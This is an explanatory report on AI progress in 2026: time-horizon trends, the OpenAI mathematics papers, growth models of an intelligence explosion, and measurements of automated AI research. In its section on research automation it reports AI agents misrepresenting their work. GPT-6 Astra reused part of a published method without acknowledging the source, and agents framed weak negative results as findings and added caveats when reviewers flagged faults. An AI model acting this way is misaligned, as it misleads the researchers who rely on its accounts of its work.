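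Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves against four measures of progress. For three of the measures, including METR's, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. METR's measure was on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. Epoch AI could not isolate the cause, because developers introduced reasoning models, increased reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and gave models more computing power to answer within the same few months.

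The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have worked hardest. The recent speed-up may therefore cover a narrower range of tasks than the headline figures suggest.

Some of the rapid growth in AI time horizons since early 2024 may reflect the scale used to measure them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. An AI that has reached three minutes can therefore get to thirty quite easily, while going from thirty minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases. Models from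 early 2024 started near the bottom of the two-to-thirty-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task-completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less reliable, because a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

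Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation of METR's trend gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability in September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes), and that the internal horizon was also growing much more slowly. Some company tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures, but a gap this large is good evidence that a steady trend on tidy tasks does not measure progress on ordinary work.

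METR's own tests had also reached their limit, and by May 2026 it warned that they could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at judgement, and METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

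Even detailed data can fail to show whether AI capabilities jumped or began to grow faster. A METR study, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and argued that a single jump could not explain the data. But dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fitted a substantial jump with the first Claude Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, both interpretations are reasonable.

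### The mathematics results of October 2026

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more, while Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it at 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, since both men had thought it unlikely.

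Fifteen months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026), called the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics.

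*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof that a computer could check. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, a small number for so much new mathematics.

Whether this was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, alone or with people, had solved dozens of open problems in recent months. If the earlier rate was 15 a month, 372 problems are about two years of progress. That is a large advance for one day, but far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required. Compared with the rate in 2024, when AI solved almost no important open problems, the release would count as centuries of progress, for much the same reason as Columbus's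 second voyage.

The single publication date is also misleading. Some of the papers on percolation, the study of how connections spread through random networks, are dated 23 and 24 September, and others are from October. OpenAI chose to publish them together. If it had released each proof when it was finished, the graph would show a steep rise over several weeks instead of a vertical line.

Lower costs explain some of the rise. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took about three hours of computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, whereas some earlier AI results had used swarms of 10,000 agents. Once a proof costs a few hundred dollars, a company can try thousands of problems and publish the successes. The number of solved problems can then rise much faster than the difficulty of the hardest problem AI can solve.

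Steady improvement in an AI can also produce a sudden rise in the number of open mathematics problems it solves. Mathematicians have already solved most of the easier problems, and they have tried and failed to solve the ones that remain. An AI that improves steadily from the level of a student to that of a good professor will solve hardly any of these. If it then becomes slightly better than the best specialists, it may solve hundreds within a few months.

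The most famous result, on the Riemann hypothesis, fits Christiano's expectation that a weaker version comes first. The hypothesis concerns the points in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 where a certain function equals zero, and says they all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8. Leech and colleagues report that the mathematician Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also getting the full hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

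Mathematicians therefore saw a jump in the number of important problems solved, but this is weak evidence of a jump in the models' ability. OpenAI could test for a jump in ability by giving the same 4,000 problems to each of its models from the previous two years, with the same budget. A gradual rise in partial results, followed by a sudden increase in complete proofs, would suggest that the models improved steadily until they could finish the proofs. If the earlier models made no progress even on the easier parts, a jump in ability would be much more likely.

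The release has not yet had much effect outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of the results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. Christiano's test measures only world output, and one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics has so far barely changed it.

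## How fast could AI that improves AI research speed up progress?

When AI can do AI research, better software speeds up progress by letting the same chips do more research. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Most attempts to forecast an intelligence explosion adapt an existing economic model of research that includes both effects.

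### The growth equation

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the level of its AI software, meaning everything besides hardware that affects what its AI can do, such as a model's architecture, its training data and the programs around it. When A doubles, the company can get twice as much useful thinking from the same chips. It might run twice as many copies of a model, or the same number of copies, each better by an equivalent amount.

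The standard equation for software progress is

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

where E is research effort and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. With β = 0.5, a team of constant size progresses half as fast once its software is four times as good.

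As long as people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Software's growth rate then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If effort rises by 10 per cent a year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software improves by about 12 per cent a year.

When AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the amount of research the chips can do. E therefore rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

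growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes two months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 3.7 months |
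| Time for ten doublings | 15 months | 28 months |
| Improvement after 30 months | Infinite | About 1,500-fold |

No real software will become infinitely good, so the equation must stop holding before that point. Even in the slowing case, software improves a thousandfold in a little over two years. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a similar example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. With r = 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

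The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.93. Eth and Davidson's examples leave out the losses from working in parallel, which amounts to setting λ at 1, so they exaggerate the change from one doubling to the next.

The equation also assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately, but developers usually have to train a new AI model first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that mathematical models inspired by economics make growth toward infinity look easier than it is because they neglect this delay.

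In the table's accelerating case, software becomes infinitely better within 30 months. If a new generation of AI instead takes over the research every two months and does not improve in between, software is about 1.3 million times better after 30 months. Growth still keeps accelerating, because each generation eventually adds about a fifth to the total number of doublings so far. A millionfold improvement might be no easier to keep up with than an infinite one.

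### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If cumulative research has doubled five times while software has doubled seven times, r is 1.4. Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing past improvements in software with the human effort behind them.

That is also the median estimate for image recognition in an analysis by Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months. The analysts measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Their 5th to 95th percentile range for r was 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Eth and Davidson also collected estimates from other areas.

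| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is very rough. The typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. But most of those programmers were not trying to improve algorithms. A preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

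Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Improvements made after training, such as better tools for the model, add to the gains from better training algorithms and might double r. Counting new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had growing computing power, which an explosion driven only by software would lack, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2.

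The adjustments are mostly judgement, and any one of them could move r from one side of 1 to the other. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is at least decently likely under these conditions, but they say nobody can be confident either way, and the range supports that caution better than a particular forecast.

GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similarly uncertain result by separating two kinds of progress that A combines. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI can do only 60 per cent of the tasks, people still have to do the rest, even if the AI becomes a hundred times more efficient. An AI that can do every task won't help much either if one copy takes up a whole data centre.

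In GovAI's model, recent capability progress appears fast enough for an explosion, but efficiency progress is borderline. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerated in a self-sustaining way in 49 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, so measuring it better could change the result considerably.

### The starting speed and the limits

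Two explosions with the same r can still differ greatly if one starts faster or has more room to continue. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that, by Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate, the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. That much extra labour might cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two months.

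However, the first AI able to replace human researchers could need a great deal of computation. If it takes thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later improvements would reduce the computation needed, so this limit would mostly delay the acceleration.

An explosion would also end eventually, because software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips. As software approaches that limit, r must fall toward zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above the level of human researchers, since humans may only be the first animals clever enough to do science.

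The distance to the limit is very uncertain. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. One estimate uses Chinchilla scaling, a formula that relates a language model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. Taken literally, the formula implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman is right to doubt the estimate, because a formula fitted to ordinary language models may not hold so far outside their range.

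The value of r matters more when software is further from its limit. If software could double only ten more times, both cases in the first table would end with the same thousandfold improvement, thirteen months apart. If it could double forty times, the slowing case would still be improving long after the accelerating case had reached the limit.

### Models of the whole process

A forecast also needs an estimate of when AI will be able to do the research. Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts with an estimate, based on the human brain, of the computing power needed to train AGI. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20 per cent of them to all of them. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the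 efficiency of the software that uses it, so better algorithms increase it just as extra chips do.

As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises, and software improves according to an equation like the one above. This increases effective compute, which lets AI automate still more tasks. Davidson's original settings led to AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same general method and arrives at 2034 with its median settings. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model progress after full automation well.

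The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons instead of the comparison with the brain. It then models an AI company's progress in three stages. AI first automates all the coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and finally improves itself without people. Taste matters most in the last stage because extra coding helps little when the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments.

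At the model's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last if improvements in taste were the only source of progress after full automation. The doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. But the full model also includes growing compute, so progress can continue quickly even when taste alone would not keep it accelerating.

In the project's earlier model, which it used for the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last. Most of the difference seems to come from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the forecasters based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. So changing one hard-to-measure quantity was enough to turn the typical result from an explosion into a slowdown, before counting any growth in compute. The forecasters have since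 added the time needed to retrain models, which reduces the chance of the fastest takeoffs.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The model does not require AI to automate coding completely or to have superhuman taste. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for more than 99 per cent automation of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, while research output rises 300 to 3,000 times.

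| Model | Main assumptions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute requirement based on the brain; gradual automation of software and hardware research | AGI in 2040 originally; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Same general method | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | Requirement based on time horizons; separate automation of coding and taste; growing compute | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation, 43% within three years |
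| METR | Eight parameters; current growth of compute and algorithms | More than 99% automation in late 2032 |
| GovAI | Fixed compute and human labour; AI must improve in both capability and efficiency | Self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations |

The AI Futures percentages are based on one forecaster's settings. He raised them to 30 and 60 per cent for his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. The models share many ideas and some data, so rough agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

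### Slow steps and weak links

Until AI can do everything, the remaining human work limits the overall speedup. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster. The automated part shrinks from 90 days to 9, but the other 10 days remain, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast.

Making the AI faster then helps less and less. If it did its part a hundred times as fast as humans, the project would go 9.2 times as fast, and at a thousand times human speed, the project would go only 9.9 times as fast. With the AI at a hundred times human speed, automating half of the remaining human work would help much more, making the project nearly 17 times as fast.

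*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues against a sudden takeoff on the grounds that when AI has automated 95 per cent of a process, the other 5 per cent might be creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that needs human time. A new technology can sometimes avoid the old bottlenecks. In the 1990s, for example, Indian drug companies invented much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but they needed years of experiments and dealings with regulators to reshape the industry.

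Progress can still be very fast under such a limit. If people do 5 per cent of the work in a process, it can become up to 20 times as fast, so that a year's progress takes about 18 days. The argument is much stronger against infinite growth than against growth that governments would struggle to keep up with.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has developed the more general idea of weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential. Total output could not exceed the output of the weakest task, even if every other task had infinite output. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

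Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain American growth since 1950. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated by 1950, 87 per cent of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

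In one set of simulations, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in this extreme case, growth doesn't explode until machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output.

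The AI industry could accelerate much sooner than the wider economy because AI researchers work mostly with software and data, while a hospital needs people to lift patients and a builder needs cement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the divide between economists and AI optimists to the importance of weak links, the slow tasks that limit overall output. Some of the apparent disagreement may arise because some people are forecasting world output and others are forecasting software.

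Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the idea of weak links to research. In his model, the speed of research depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A small improvement in AI's productivity speeds up research in proportion to the share of the budget spent on machines. If that share is 30 per cent, making the machines 1 per cent more productive speeds up research by about 0.3 per cent.

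AI's share of the budget falls as it improves at a fixed set of tasks, because more of the budget goes to work only people can do. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks and bottlenecks are as strong as in the 100-day project. When AI is only just worth using, it takes 90 per cent of the budget. Once it is ten times as cost-effective as people, it takes 47 per cent, so a further improvement has about half as much effect as it would have had at first. More intelligence is still useful, but extending AI to new tasks is increasingly the best way to speed up research.

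### Compute for experiments

Full automation would remove the limit set by the number of human researchers, but automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Ten million copies of an excellent researcher might have to wait for results from the same few experiments. This is the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion driven only by software, because it applies even if AI can do every research task better than people.

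Compute limits progress less when a laboratory can more easily substitute labour for it. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, a laboratory needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. At 1, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. The table assumes that labour and compute contribute equally at the start and that compute then stays fixed.

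| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

If research labour increases tenfold, an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 0.8 gives nearly the same result as an elasticity of 1. But as labour increases without limit, research output can rise at most sixteenfold if the elasticity is 0.8, whereas it has no upper limit if the elasticity is 1. Past data are poor evidence about what would happen with a thousand times more researchers for the same number of chips, because no AI company has been in that position.

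Past growth in compute also makes r hard to estimate. Suppose that over ten years the number of researchers rises eightfold, compute for experiments rises about a thousandfold, and software becomes 64 times better. The number of researchers doubles three times and software quality doubles six times, so an analyst who counts only people will get r = 2. If people and compute contribute equally, research effort doubles about six and a half times, and r is about 0.92.

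With fixed hardware, r could be lower still. If better software gives the company more AI researchers but no more experiments, only half of the research input grows, and r falls to 0.46. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs at the same rate, both halves grow and r stays at 0.92. The same history can thus suggest a rapid explosion or a clear slowdown.

Eth and Davidson argue that experiments would need less compute as algorithms improve. If better algorithms let someone train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI systems doing research could also find bugs before starting a run, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could spend more time on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

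Jaffe and Sherburn's tests suggest that good judgement can save compute, but one such saving would not sustain an explosion. AI would have to keep finding better ways to use the same chips, and an AI that already chose experiments almost perfectly would have little left to gain from better judgement.

A sceptic can reply that small experiments may miss the discoveries that matter. Forethought's discussion gives the examples of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts that handle different inputs. Their advantages appeared only at large scale, so a laboratory that tested them on small models might have rejected both. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger computers became available, and these would run out if hardware stopped growing.

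Eth and Davidson's best counterexample is GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI predicted accurately from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. This is good evidence that researchers can predict how a known design will behave when they enlarge it, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a new design before its advantages appear. They might still recognise it if its performance improved even slightly faster with size than the old design's, because they could extend both trends and see where they crossed.

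Training time is a separate constraint. A laboratory whose models take two months to train can't produce a new generation every week, however many ideas it has. Eth and Davidson answer that it could use some of its gains to train faster. If its software became thirty times more efficient, it could train the next model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making that model better. Because each generation would give up some capability to arrive sooner, training time would slow an explosion even if it did not prevent one.

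Companies also have no reason to keep their hardware fixed. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips and helps build more of them. Davidson estimated r at about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, well above his and Eth's estimate for software, though he thought 5 might be somewhat too high. New chips need factories and electricity, so the two hardware loops would start more slowly, but they could restart progress after software had stalled.

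### Where the two sides disagree

The strongest sceptical position combines several of these points. It holds that human work, or experiments that only large computers can run, remains essential, that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is well below 1, and that β rises as researchers use up the ideas in the current approach to AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that present systems are much better at exploiting an established approach than at inventing a new one. On these assumptions, automation brings a few years of faster progress and then a slowdown.

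The strongest reply assumes that the elasticity is close to 1 and that better software makes useful experiments need less compute, as well as producing more researchers. It also requires an r above 1 with fixed hardware, training times that keep falling, and a limit far above human ability. Several years of progress could fit into one year even if some of these conditions don't hold. The slowing case in the first table did not meet the condition on r, and software still became a thousand times better in 28 months.

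Some prominent forecasters have recently come to expect faster progress. Patel, who in 2025 stressed how much current AI still had to learn in deployment, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon. These changes of mind reflect how the forecasters interpret recent results and don't measure the elasticity.

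AI companies could estimate the speedup directly. A company could give some projects ten times as many AI researchers and others ten times as much compute, then compare their progress after a few months. It could also check how often methods that look promising on small models still work on large ones. Forethought notes that the companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and discusses the case for making the data public.

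## How much of AI research is automated in 2026?

AI writes most of the code at some leading AI companies, and it often beats people at running experiments toward a goal someone else has set. It is less reliable at proposing experiments, and weakest at choosing problems and judging results. Nobody has a good overall percentage, because an hour of coding and a decision about what to study next have no common unit.

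Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. The most detailed figures are in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic sells the models it describes, but it also reports several weaknesses in its data.

### Writing code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If Claude uses 200 lines to solve a problem that a careful programmer would solve in 50, the extra 150 count as output even though they make the program harder to maintain.

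Claude has also become more reliable. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding problems reached 76 per cent in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Anthropic counted a session as a success if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and it may miss the same mistakes as the copy it was grading.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

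Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., METR, 2025) reports a controlled trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

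In February 2026 METR reported on a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. This excluded much of the work on which AI helps most.

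Both trials took place outside AI companies and used weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in March, so they don't rule out a fourfold gain. But they are a good reason not to accept one based on a survey alone.

### Running specified experiments

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

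The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from real training runs, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. In less than a year, Claude went from scoring slightly below a skilled researcher to scoring far above one, at least on a task where it could time every attempt and immediately try again.

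According to The Decoder, OpenAI described a larger example in which GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is further training to make a model useful after it has learned from a large body of data. OpenAI said Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks.

Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, defined as help equivalent to giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Both statements can be true if post-training Luna mostly meant following a procedure OpenAI's researchers had already worked out.

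### Proposing experiments

Anthropic's best evidence that AI can propose its own experiments comes from AI safety research on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem when they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A method's score is the share of the gap it recovers between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If those accuracies were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 per cent would recover half of the gap.

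Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, designing every experiment themselves and sharing their findings as they worked. In the example above, the researchers would have reached 64.6 per cent accuracy and the agents 79.4 per cent.

The agents had more time, though. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have had 80 hours between them. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment is still good evidence that agents can generate and test useful ideas when they have a reliable score to improve.

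Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) set a higher standard by testing whether AI could invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the AI had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and an existing method to beat, but no internet access.

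Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and left out gains that came from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seemed to come from existing methods.

By the time Owen and Bye finished, companies had released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Having the right idea was not enough for either model to match the original result. Making a new training method work evidently takes more skill than speeding up code that already runs.

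The comparison sets a demanding standard for the models, because Epoch AI chose SDPO already knowing that it had succeeded. Most human ideas for training methods fail too, and a typical research team with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. The agents in the supervision experiment had an easier baseline to beat, one week of work by two people rather than a finished paper.

### Choosing problems and judging results

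A researcher without a score to improve has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used "shadow evaluations" to test whether AI agents can do this kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

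Others had tested AI-written papers by submitting them to ordinary peer review, and one passed the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. But reviewers are inconsistent, and much easier to fool than authors who have spent months on the question. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Anyone who can generate papers with little effort can also submit dozens and report only the one that gets in.

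Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and separate computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses much like those of the original authors. They then tested these on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Other AI systems reviewed the work at the agents' request and pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

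Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all of the failures recurred, so the result probably isn't specific to one system.

Anthropic has also tested judgement one decision at a time. It collected 129 moments from research sessions when an employee took a wrong turn, then asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the employee's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent in April 2026.

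The rise is encouraging, but these were all cases where the employee had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the employee had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model whose suggestions won 64 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other would win 42 per cent overall, and less against researchers who usually choose well. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests and *IdeaTaste* also found that models were weak at judging which results and ideas deserved attention.

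### More output without faster progress

Anthropic says that human review has become a new bottleneck as the company produces more code. Suppose a team of programmers makes 40 changes a week, and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of 20 hours. If the team makes eight times as many changes, reviewing them takes 160 hours, which is the full working week of four people. Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change. When the company tested this on past work, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

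Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to do it, so the fixes made its product more reliable without saving four years of research.

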